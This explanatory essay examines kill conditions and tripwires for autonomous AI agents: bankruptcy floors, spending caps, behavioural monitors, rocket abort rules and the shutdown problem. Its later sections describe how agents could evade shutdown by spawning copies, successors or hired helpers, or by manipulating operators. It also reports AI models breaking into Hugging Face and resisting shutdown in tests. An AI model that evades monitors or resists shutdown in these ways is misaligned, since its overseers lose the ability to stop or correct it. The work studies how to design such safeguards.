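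Anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain by adding money to its wallet, Hu and Fangting warn. The agent's code, data and address remain on the ledger, and the address accepts payments from anyone. Investors who hold the agent's tokens may want to revive it, and so may someone who profits from the harm it does. A stranger could even revive it by accident, by sending a small sum to the wrong address.

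An agent on a rented server is less durable, because the host will probably delete its data some time after the rent payments stop. If there were no other copy, running out of money would then end the agent permanently. But when the data is deleted depends on the host's policy, and a supporter could pay the overdue rent before that happens.

To make bankruptcy final, the deployer should have the program record when its balance falls below a set floor, in a form it cannot later reverse. The program should then take on no more work, even if the balance recovers. It can then settle its remaining business and erase its keys, including at least one that no key service can recompute.

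The floor has to be above zero because an agent with no money cannot pay the transaction fee to record its end or rent the server time to erase its keys. If closing an agent's accounts costs $20, a floor of $50 leaves a margin for higher fees. Another safeguard is a contract function that anyone can call, at their own expense, once the balance is too low.

Under such a rule, a customer who pays two days late could permanently end a profitable agent, so the program should wait a few days before treating a low balance as final. That delay gives supporters time to add money, and they can do this whenever the balance gets low. A floor therefore ends only agents that nobody is willing to pay for. Donations can't keep an agent running past a lifetime cap, because the cap counts what the agent has spent.

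### Spore.fun's rule of self-destruction

Spore.fun, the platform on which AI agents issue crypto tokens and breed successors, made earning money a condition of survival. In his launch essay, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, Phala's founder Tong (2024) explained that agents would use their earnings to rent enclave servers from Phala. Unsuccessful agents would self-destruct, and their resources would return to the system. The pseudonymous cryptocurrency writer 0xjs lists the project's "Ten Commandments". The second requires an AI to create its own wealth, and the fourth is "Failure means self-destruction." Phala also advertises that "failures self-destruct". These documents present the commandments as platform rules, but none shows that the commandments were in the instructions to an agent's language model.

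Accounts of how the project defined failure differ. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says that an agent was to self-destruct and leave its remaining money to a common treasury if its token did not reach a total value of $500,000 within a set period, such as 14 days. The developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu and colleagues) described a rule triggered by two weeks of falling value. An agent whose token reached $600,000 before the deadline and then fell for two weeks would trigger only the second rule. An agent could also run out of money for rent without triggering either.

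Spore.fun opened to the public on 25 December 2024. Its original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead and only the original was still running. Hu and Rong attribute the end of breeding to outside pressures and do not give a cause of death for each agent. The record therefore doesn't show how often the self-destruct rule fired, or whether "dead" agents had lost their keys or had only stopped running.

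One of those outside pressures exposed a weakness in using market value as a trigger. Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought a new agent's tokens as soon as they appeared. Ordinary buyers then stayed away, and the agent lost its funding. According to Hu and Rong, snipers wiped out an entire early generation this way. The rule was based on the assumption that a low price meant a poor agent, but outsiders could lower the price for their own profit before the agent had done anything.

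The survivor gained most of its financial security from a burst of speculation in its first few days. About a week after the launch, 0xjs put the total value of the agent's tokens at $40 million and the agent's own holdings at $4.3 million. By May the total value had fallen by about 97 per cent, to $1.1 million, but the agent's wallet still held $114,072. At a dollar an hour, that would pay for 13 years of operation if the agent could convert it all to cash. The agent was no longer realistically at risk of shutting down for lack of money.

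Humans also had more control over Spore.fun than its commandments suggest. The developers twice rewrote the launch process to protect new agents from snipers, and they kept a kill switch that let them end any agent at will. Spore.fun therefore did not test agents that nobody can stop, and its 13 deaths are weak evidence that a market rule alone would end such an agent.

### Harms that cost almost nothing

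A spending cap is most useful when the spending itself is the harm, as with a runaway bill or an agent that wastes its depositors' money. A cap also makes it harder for an agent to buy large amounts of computing. Other harms cost far too little for a cap to prevent. Zittrain's imagined agent harasses one person online on a budget of $500. If running the agent costs a dollar an hour, it can operate continuously for three weeks. If it works for only ten minutes a day, the same money lasts more than eight years, and its daily spending stays below any plausible cap.

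An agent can publish a stolen password or delete a company's records for a fraction of a cent. A rule that stops the agent when its money runs out works even less well against fraud, because a successful fraud adds to the balance. A cap low enough to prevent all of these would also prevent the agent from doing any useful work.

Budgets for particular actions target harm more directly than overall budgets do. Ye and Tan's contracts can limit calls to each tool separately, so a deployer could allow an agent 50 emails in its lifetime and no deletions. That would stop a campaign of thousands of messages but not a single email containing a password, because the limit counts emails without checking their contents.

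## Behavioural tripwires: what a machine can detect in time

A tripwire stops an agent because of something the agent has done. A monitor records the agent's actions and applies a fixed test to the record each time it grows. If the actions so far are *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₜ, the rule is

stop at the first *t* for which test(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) = 1

A spending cap fits this pattern but checks only payments. A tripwire can also respond to a message, a deleted file or a sequence of steps that look harmless one by one, so it could catch some of the harms that a cap misses because they involve little spending. This works only if the test gives the right answer from the record alone, before the damage happens.

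### Measurements and judgements

A program can apply some tests mechanically, such as whether a payment goes to an address on a forbidden list or whether the agent has lost more than $5,000 since launch. Anyone who repeats these checks on the same record gets the same answer. Other tests require judgement, such as whether a message is harmful or deceptive. No formula can settle that, so designers usually use another language model to judge, and it is sometimes wrong.

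Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, illustrates the difference with an assistant that can send email and transfer money. A daily limit on transfers to any one recipient is a measurement, provided a trusted clock supplies the date. A ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission is also a measurement. But a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires a fallible judge, human or machine, to recognise personal information.

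Measurements also take much less time and computation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes "gates", short programs that examine the tool an agent wants to use, the details of the request and the current state of the database, then allow or reject the action without consulting a model. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into such gates, compared them with a model that rereads the whole conversation before every action that changes something. Over 250 simulated airline-service conversations, the model made 347 checks and lengthened the average simulation by 74 per cent, whereas a gate takes microseconds.

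Writing the measurement is harder than running it. *NOMOS* found that the rules a language model extracts from a written policy are "not safe to enforce mechanically". Most of the defects fell into a few recurring types that a simple program can find by comparing the rule with the descriptions of the agent's tools. One defect showed up only in recordings of agents at work, so a deployer who cannot correct a rule after launch needs to test it on such recordings beforehand.

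### Rules that a monitor can enforce by watching

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a step that would break the rule. He showed that it can enforce only rules whose violation appears at a definite point in the record. More exactly, such a rule has to meet three conditions:

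- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without knowing what the program would have done in other circumstances.
- Once a record breaks the rule, nothing the program does later can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call these rules safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. It lets every message through until the program reads one, then halts the program at its first attempt to send a message.

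A monitor can't detect a violation of a rule that a seller must deliver whatever a customer has paid for, with no deadline, because the seller may still deliver tomorrow however long the customer has waited. The monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. The rule "Repay every depositor eventually" has the same defect when given to an agent.

A deadline sets a moment when failure can be detected, but halting a program doesn't stop the clock. If an agent must repay a depositor within 24 hours and has not done so after 23, stopping it guarantees it will miss the deadline. A tripwire can still prevent a late agent from taking new deposits, but it cannot protect the first depositor. Schneider points out that counting steps instead of seconds avoids this problem, since a halted program takes no more steps.

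Rules against leaking secrets fail the first condition. A public message reveals a secret if a different secret would have changed the message, and a monitor cannot determine that from a single run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent has read the secret. This prevents the leak but also blocks a good deal of harmless work.

Ray extends Schneider's result to AI agents whose actions nobody can reverse. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule, but one that must allow or refuse the payment immediately cannot. A deployer can therefore make more rules enforceable by delaying the agent's actions, for instance by holding large payments for a day.

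Like any wrapper, a monitor works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Schneider warns that some ways of sending a message may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and an agent with a web browser has a great many ways to send one.

### The undecidability argument

A more sweeping objection holds that no machine can reliably recognise harmful programs. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016 preprint, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues list tripwires among the proposed ways to control a machine far more intelligent than people, then argue that containing such a machine is impossible in principle. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s to be unsolvable in general, since no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.

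Suppose that a program called Harm could always tell whether running a given program would harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and construct a new program:

HaltHarm(*T*, *I*): run *T* on *I* in isolation, and when it finishes, harm people

HaltHarm does harm if and only if *T* finishes, so running Harm on HaltHarm would determine whether *T* ever stops. No program can determine this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

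The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is sound. It rules out a control strategy that always stops the machine if it would do harm and always lets it run otherwise. A kill condition doesn't have to meet the second requirement. A cautious monitor may stop many harmless programs, so it doesn't have to decide every case correctly.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes this reply precise. Let *P* be all the safe programs and *O* the ones that a gatekeeper is obliged to let through. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable set *A* that satisfies

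*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

The set *A* must contain every program in *O* and no unsafe program, but it may leave out any number of other safe ones. The widely used eBPF verifier for operating system extensions already works this way, admitting only the extensions it can prove safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this answer and rejected it. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs more freedom than any list of permitted actions would allow. Their objection is that a list makes the machine less useful, but how much less depends on the job. An agent that only needs to trade tokens on one exchange loses little from a short list.

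A tripwire also has an easier task than a gatekeeper, because it monitors what a program does instead of predicting what it will do. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. No such number exists if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved it, so nobody can certify that the program will never open the safe. A tripwire can still halt the program if it tries to do so.

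Setting an expiry makes it possible in theory to predict what a program will do, since it can run for only a fixed number of steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program to the end. Predicting what an agent will do also requires predicting every message and price it will receive.

To test how often the obstacle matters in practice, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching the first 8 steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe programs, depending on their length, but watching 128 steps missed none. When he wrote a program to defeat each checker, every checker that ran for less than the full time failed. Short tests are therefore good evidence about careless programs, but not about programs designed to pass them.

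In this argument, the forbidden act is always a definite event, such as opening the safe, but harm to people rarely appears as a single entry in a record. Pérez-Acle suggests writing rules, where possible, about something a program must visibly do, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A deployer could require an agent to give an hour's notice of every payment above $1,000, and stop it the first time it tries to pay without notice. Such a rule is easy to check, but an agent could still give the required notice of a fraudulent payment.

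### How long an agent survives its false alarms

A monitor that is almost never wrong can still end a busy agent quickly. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, with one false alarm per million harmless actions, has an average life of

1 / (10,000 × 0.000001) = 100 days

Its chance of surviving *t* days is about e^(−*t*/100), or 74 per cent after a month. The table shows the effect of different error rates at the same pace of work.

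| False alarm rate | Average life | Chance of surviving a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 actions | 10 days | practically none |
| 1 per million | 100 days | 3% |
| 1 per 10 million | 2.7 years | 69% |
| 1 per 100 million | 27 years | 96% |

For the agent to have a 95 per cent chance of lasting a year, the monitor can raise only one false alarm in about 70 million actions. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate before launch, a deployer would have to run the monitor on about 210 million harmless actions without an alarm, which is 58 years of this agent's work.

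These figures are mainly a problem for tripwires that rely on judgements. Measurements, such as checking an address against a forbidden list, make no random errors, but wrong data can set them off, as when a faulty price feed shows a loss that never happened. The figures also cover only accidental triggers. Outsiders may set off a tripwire on purpose, and so could an agent that sought its own shutdown.

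False alarms tend to cluster, as missed heartbeats do, so requiring two alarms before a shutdown helps much less than it would if the errors were independent. A model that misclassifies one legitimate refund as fraud will probably misclassify the next fifty as well. The deployer should therefore require the second alarm to come from a different kind of evidence.

### Why a kill needs stronger evidence than a pause

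Most judges produce a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold at which the score triggers a shutdown. A higher threshold causes fewer false shutdowns but more missed violations. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, to show that for any given information about an action, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false shutdowns. Combining several judges cannot improve on that limit if they all use the same information. Improving on it requires new information, such as a bank's record of where the money actually went.

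Where to set the threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the agent is doing harm. If stopping would prevent a loss of *H*, and stopping a healthy agent would cost *C*, then stopping is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose the harm *H* is $100,000. If pausing a healthy agent costs $500, a pause is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.5 per cent. If permanently shutting down a healthy agent would destroy a business worth $50,000, the probability must exceed 33 per cent to justify the shutdown. An irreversible kill therefore needs a much higher threshold than a pause, as long as the pause would prevent the same harm.

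When an ordinary agent is paused, a person investigates. An agent without a controller needs a rule for what happens next, or the pause will become permanent or end with nothing resolved. The program could run a slower, more demanding test, such as checking every recent payment against outside records, and then resume or erase its keys. If a single action can do all the harm, pausing afterwards doesn't help, so the monitor has to judge that action before it takes effect, using whatever evidence it has.

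### Rockets: rules loaded before launch

Rocket flight is the most mature use of tripwires fixed in advance. Large rockets carry a flight termination system, which blows the vehicle open or shuts down its engines if it strays off course. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, requires operators to be able to abort a flight unless they can show by other means that the public is safe enough, for example because the vehicle is sufficiently reliable.

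The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) describes how operators can write flight abort rules. They consider normal flights, flights that deviate but could still complete a useful mission, and malfunctions. They then set limits on measurable quantities such as altitude, direction and the point where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped immediately. They add a buffer for delays in the hardware, software, communications and the safety officer's decision. Operators also decide how long a flight may continue without tracking data and when the abort rules stop applying. An abort should never increase the risk, and operators have to validate the rules and assess the remaining danger.

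The first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, on 25 May 2017, ended in a false shutdown. According to the company's statement in SpaceNews, ground equipment lost contact with the rocket four minutes after launch, at an altitude of 224 km. Range safety officials then gave the command to terminate the flight, as their standard procedure for lost data required. The on-board system responded by shutting down the engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

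The rocket was working properly. A contractor had failed to switch on error correction in a device that translated radio signals into position data, and as a result much of the data arrived corrupted. Rocket Lab's own receivers got intact data, which showed the rocket on course for orbit. Its chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed "an incorrect tick box". The rule was reasonable, since a rocket that nobody can track may be heading anywhere, but one misconfigured device was enough to trigger it.

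Designers of agent monitors must also decide what happens when data is missing. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* do the opposite of what the range officials did. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the agent's action through, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That is sensible when an engineer will read the error log and repair the gate, but nobody would do so in a sealed agent. A second, independent gate would reduce the risk, as a second source of tracking data would have helped Electron.

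On Starship's first full test flight, on 20 April 2023, the failure came later, between the destruct command and its effect. After the rocket began to tumble, its autonomous system "automatically issued a destruct command", according to SpaceX's account, which O'Callaghan reports in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Elon Musk later said that SpaceX "did initiate" flight termination, which could suggest that a person triggered it. The detonators fired as expected, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. Musk said that the explosive had taken "way too long to rupture the tanks" and that the air may have helped to destroy the vehicle.

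SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* (2023) says that soon after the flight, the FAA relayed SpaceX's report that the termination system had "activated as intended". The trigger and detonators did work as intended, but they did not destroy the rocket as intended. The FAA required 63 corrective actions before another launch, partly because the termination system was inadequate. A deployer can make the same mistake by testing whether a tripwire fires but not how many more messages or payments the agent sends afterwards.

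Autonomous termination systems became attractive partly because they are fast. O'Callaghan quotes a NASA official who says that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide to terminate a flight, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. SpaceX first flew a Falcon 9 with an autonomous system in 2017. A machine also applies the rule when people might hesitate. In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a termination system veered off course and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, and other reports suggest hundreds. A retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use the system for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

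Rocket engineers have advantages that people who deploy agents lack. They can use physics to work out where a rocket can go next, the danger depends mainly on where the debris would fall, and the flight lasts only minutes. Even so, a healthy rocket has been destroyed under their rules, and a tumbling one was not broken up promptly.

### Predicting a violation a few steps ahead

The most ambitious tripwires for AI agents try to act before a violation. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. No single step is forbidden, but together they leak data. The paper's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It then uses twelve fixed rules to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe"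 to "violated".

They recorded agents at work on simulated office tasks and used 285 of the runs to estimate how often an agent moves from each level to each other level in one step. These probabilities form a matrix *P*, with a separate one for each of four types of task. For an agent at level *i*,

chance of a violation within *h* steps = the entry for (*i*, violated) in *P*^*h*

The monitor intervenes when the chance of a violation within five steps passes a threshold. In communication tasks, that chance was 85 per cent once an agent had reached even the "mild" level. In debugging and system administration, it stayed below 5 per cent at every level.

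In 72 further runs, the monitor detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7 per cent), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 harmless runs (11.8 per cent). A language model that judged each action separately detected 52.6 per cent of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2 per cent of the harmless runs. The samples are small, so the monitor's actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from 5 to 27 per cent.

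The result is less impressive than it looks, because the type of task almost determined the outcome. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, regardless of the agent's behaviour, would have almost exactly matched the monitor's score, catching 97 per cent of the violations with false alarms in 12 per cent of harmless runs.

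The definition of a violation also favours the monitor, which uses the same categories as the definition, while the language models had to decide what counted as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori count an external email as a violation if the agent has previously read sensitive data, even if the email contains none of it. They acknowledge that this may inflate the violation count.

The monitor would be unusable as a kill condition at this error rate. An agent that did only harmless tasks would last 8.5 of them on average. If one task in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every real one. Its measures of data exposure and tool use also never fall, so reading a password file once counts against an agent permanently. This suits a task of 25 steps but not an agent meant to run for years. A brief pause or an extra check before the next email would be a more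 sensible response to its alarms.

### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI changed its procedure after the breach of Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 26 August 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. When the monitor finds dangerous or misaligned actions, it pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

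The default is the important part because it makes uncertainty lead to a pause instead of further waiting. But people still carry out the pause, so the procedure is a live off switch with a deadline rather than a kill condition fixed at launch. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two House Democrats on 2 September that its engineers were building this capability.

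An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes about 208 in thirty minutes. At that rate, a warning of 3.7 steps gives only 32 seconds. Human review could keep up only if the agent were already paused while responders investigated. A sealed agent has no responders to page, so this kind of monitor would have to act on its own alarms, including false ones.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had already used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitoring better at detecting such behaviour. The comparison also doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work, which matters most for an automatic shutdown.

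Anthropic's results with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how uneven such judgements can be. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 on only some runs.

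## How an agent could outlast its conditions

A kill condition can fire on time without ending what the agent was doing. By then the agent may have started a copy on another machine, moved money to a new wallet or paid somebody to finish a job. How much a shutdown achieves depends on what the condition covers and whether the agent has any reason to prepare for being shut down.

### Instance, assets and lineage

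Suppose a deployer wants a trading agent to end on 1 March. A timer in the enclave program applies to one instance, the copy running in that enclave. An expiry date on the agent's trading account applies to an asset, so it affects every copy that uses the account, on any machine, but not a copy that has opened its own account. The most ambitious rule would apply to the lineage, which includes every copy, helper and successor descended from the agent, even programs that share none of its code or keys.

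*Human Control* (2023) defines shutdown to include the system "and any subagents". It also distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. By this definition, an agent that obeys its timer on 1 March has not shut down if one of its subagents is still trading on 2 March.

| What may continue | Why the agent's own timer doesn't stop it | What would extend the rule to it |
|---|---|---|
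| A copy of the same program | It has its own timer, and a limit on running time starts again from zero | A calendar date in the code, and an essential key that cannot leave the first enclave |
| A successor | Whoever writes the new program chooses its rules | A wrapper that prevents the agent from launching programs |
| A delegate, such as another company's agent | It has its own deployer and its own conditions | Payment only for work finished by the end date |
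| A hired person | The job doesn't require the agent to be running | Payment only for work finished by the end date |

Qu and colleagues point out that platforms such as RentaHuman already let agents hire people for physical tasks. If an agent pays someone in February to put up posters in April, that person can do so even if the agent no longer exists. Withholding payment removes the financial incentive, but a person who believes in the cause may carry on unpaid. Authorities can at least enforce the law more easily against people than against software without an owner.

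Preventing successors also limits the work an agent can do. An agent that cannot launch programs can still trade or write articles, but it cannot do much of the software work that customers would pay for.

### When copies appear faster than anyone removes them

An agent that can copy itself no longer depends on any one machine. Qu and colleagues say that its lineage can persist when

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

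The left side is the rate at which working copies come online, and the right side is the rate at which hosts or authorities remove them. Suppose each copy starts 0.3 new copies a week on average and has a removal rate of 0.2 a week. The expected number then grows by about 10 per cent a week, so one copy becomes about 181 in a year. If the two rates are swapped, the expected number after a year is below 0.01.

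Meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee survival. If copies multiply and disappear independently, a lineage that starts from one copy has a 0.2/0.3, or two in three, chance of eventually dying out. For a lineage of ten copies, the chance is (2/3)^10, or about 2 per cent, so removing copies early is far more effective than removing them late. However, if all the copies rent their language model from one company or draw on one wallet, they are not independent, and a single decision can stop them all.

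An expiry that every copy inherits also affects the outcome. If each copy stops *H* weeks after its own launch, the average number of new copies it leaves is

(0.3/0.2) × (1 − e^(−0.2*H*))

With a five-week limit, each copy makes an average of 0.95 new copies, so the lineage dies out. With a ten-week limit the average is 1.3, and the lineage can keep growing even though no copy lives longer than ten weeks. A calendar date works regardless of these rates because every copy stops on the same day.

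Both kinds of expiry depend on every copy keeping the rule. If an error or a deliberate change removes it from one copy in a thousand, that copy can outlive the others and multiply. After the end date, every surviving copy would lack the rule.

The cost of computing slows this process. Writing in Hyperdimensional, Ball calls it the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI, since large models cost much more to run than ordinary software. The agent in the earlier example earns $200 a week and costs $168 a week to run, which leaves $32. If a new copy needs its first week's costs in advance, the agent can afford one about every five weeks. The number of copies won't grow if defenders remove each one sooner than that, on average.

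In April 2026, Qu and colleagues listed several other limits. Agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake can spread through a long job. An agent that changes its own memory or methods may lose abilities it already had. Most existing examples earn money in only one way, usually by issuing crypto tokens, and a platform can end that income by changing its policy. No comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and costs together, so it was hard to judge how close agents were to supporting themselves.

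An agent can also escape its limits without trying to outlive its operators. Ball notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not copy their own models or try to get other computers to run on.

### Why an agent might avoid its end

A deployer can program an agent to copy itself, in which case the agent needs no motive of its own. But there is also an argument that an agent might try to outlast its end without anyone intending it. The argument has four premises:

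1. The agent acts as though it is pursuing a goal.
2. What happens after its end affects how far it achieves that goal.
3. It can foresee the end and do something about it.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs the benefit of doing so.

If all four are true, the agent has a reason to postpone its end, to advance its goal as far as possible beforehand, or to leave a successor. The goal does not have to involve survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley, 2024, *The shutdown problem*).

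Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) worried in *Corrigibility* that an agent with a shutdown button might manipulate its programmers into not pressing it, or construct new agents that have no button. A fixed expiry date makes such manipulation pointless because nobody can extend it. But an agent that knows the date from the start has its whole lifetime to prepare a successor. A renewable lease or a dead man's switch makes persuasion useful again because somebody has to agree to renew the lease or send the heartbeat.

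The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, and that self-preservation can help with one while harming others. An agent that also values doing what people want may lose more than it gains by running past its intended end. Thorstad's example is a dog that would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that people have noticed a danger, which gives the agent another reason to comply.

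That last reason is weaker for a condition fixed at launch. An order to stop today suggests that something has gone wrong, but an expiry date chosen a year ago gives the agent no such evidence when it arrives. The published rule still expresses the deployer's wishes, so an agent that cares about them has a reason to comply. However, it is hard to find out whether an agent does care. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that developers cannot check whether an agent has learned what they meant to teach it.

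### Short horizons and limited goals

The argument fails if the agent doesn't care about anything after its end. A developer might try to achieve this by making the agent impatient. Thornley tests this with an agent that discovers facts and would rather find 101 in the second period than 50 in the first. If the agent is indifferent between shutting down and spending the second period idle, it would give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding the 101.

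Thornley proves that, under a few assumptions about consistent preferences, even a slightly patient agent will sometimes give something up to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and that more patient agents will give up more. The proof doesn't apply to an agent with no patience, but such an agent would be of little use because it would never accept a small loss now for a large gain later.

Impatience delays an agent's motive to outlast its expiry date. Suppose an agent values each day's output half as much as the previous day's. On its last day, all the days it might gain by surviving are together worth one day's output, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Thirty days earlier, they are worth about a billionth of that. The agent would have almost no reason to prepare early, and on the last day it would reject any way of surviving that meant giving up more than a day's output. But it would also reject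 almost any project whose benefits took a month to arrive.

Another approach is to limit the goal. An agent whose goal is to earn as much as possible during its lifetime has no use for a successor that runs after it ends. It still has a reason to extend its lifetime, so the deployer should choose a goal that is measured on a fixed date, such as the highest possible balance in a particular account on 1 March. Neither a longer life nor a successor working in April would increase that balance.

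A limited goal creates problems of its own. The agent would have no reason to care about debts due on 2 March. Helpers it started in February would keep running unless they also had end dates. The deployer would also have to trust that training had produced exactly this goal and not a general desire for money.

### Indifference to shutdown

Soares and colleagues tried to remove the motive by compensating the agent for being shut down. Their agent has two utility functions, which are numerical measures of how much it values each outcome. *U*ₙ applies during normal work, and *U*ₛ rewards it for shutting down after somebody presses the button. If *a* is the agent's earlier action, a press also gives it a correction of

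*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*]

where E stands for the expected value. The correction makes a press exactly as good for the agent, on average, as no press. The agent will therefore give up nothing to prevent a press or to cause one.

Unfortunately, it also won't sacrifice anything to make its successors obey. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for construction machinery. If making the machines respond to the stop button takes even slightly more effort, the agent will leave that feature out, however low the result scores on *U*ₛ.

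The correction also gives the agent a reason to arrange a press when a gamble goes badly. Suppose the agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent arranges for a press whenever the coin lands tails, the only outcome without a press is heads, which is worth 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", and they did not find a utility function that met all their requirements.

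Thornley later proposed training agents to have preferences only between lives of equal length. Such an agent can prefer one 30-day life to another but has no preference between a 30-day life and a 60-day one, so it won't give up anything to change when it shuts down. Perfect copies of the agent would share this neutrality. Thornley thinks making a capable successor without this neutrality would probably require a training process, which people could watch for.

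An agent that is neutral about how long it lives can still care about what happens afterwards. Given two lives that both end on 1 March, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, the standard example of a misguided goal, would prefer the one that leaves a paperclip factory running. Thornley accepts that new agents are a concern, because a neutral agent may create them just to get more work done.

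Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1 with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal $2 with a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown. If it survives, it earns a further $100 either way. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it. If the deployer has given up control, nobody can retrain it, and the threat of a tripwire would not deter it.

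Thorstad objects that neutrality also reduces performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to be almost perfectly neutral. Thorstad notes that in games where an agent can collect more coins by making the game last longer, a neutral agent chooses at random between the long and short versions and collects fewer coins on average. This matters less for an agent with a fixed expiry, because its deployer doesn't want it to extend its life.

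### Making shutdown the goal

A more radical proposal is to give the agent the goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown seeking AI* that if such a system worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming people, so its goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea using two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The system's main goal is to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, and its second goal is to be helpful. The shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. Developers make the inner sandbox weak enough that a system with any ability that would worry them can get out of it. A system that cannot get out does useful work instead.

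For example, developers could create a public website that triggers the shutdown as soon as the system visits it, so that gaining open internet access would end the system immediately. This could work for a confined system, but a self-sovereign agent has to go online to earn money and rent servers, so the same trigger would shut it down on its first day.

The goal of shutting down could also lead an agent to cause harm or keep running. Conitzer worries that the system might first start other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay its shutdown while it changes the world in ways that make success more likely. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to press its own shutdown button might do harm so that people would press it, an objection that Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent might come to value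 the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and keep running so that it could go on taking them.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous system, but it needs four assumptions:

- Any dangerous system has more than enough ability to leave the inner sandbox.
- Before building a dangerous system, developers test one that can leave the sandbox but is not yet dangerous.
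- That system immediately chooses to shut down.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

The last assumption is about how people respond to a shutdown, and commercial pressure works against it. A system that has shut itself down does no useful work, so its developers will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer says that doing this immediately would make the original safeguard pointless. A deployer who has given up control cannot restart the same agent, but that deployer, or anyone else with the code, can still launch a new one that has more difficulty shutting itself down.

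### The limits of shutdown tests

Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, but the evidence is narrow. Thorstad examines the study he considers most comprehensive, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a single task that involved no significant harm. When the models were explicitly told to allow the shutdown, most of the resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why people wanted the shutdown.

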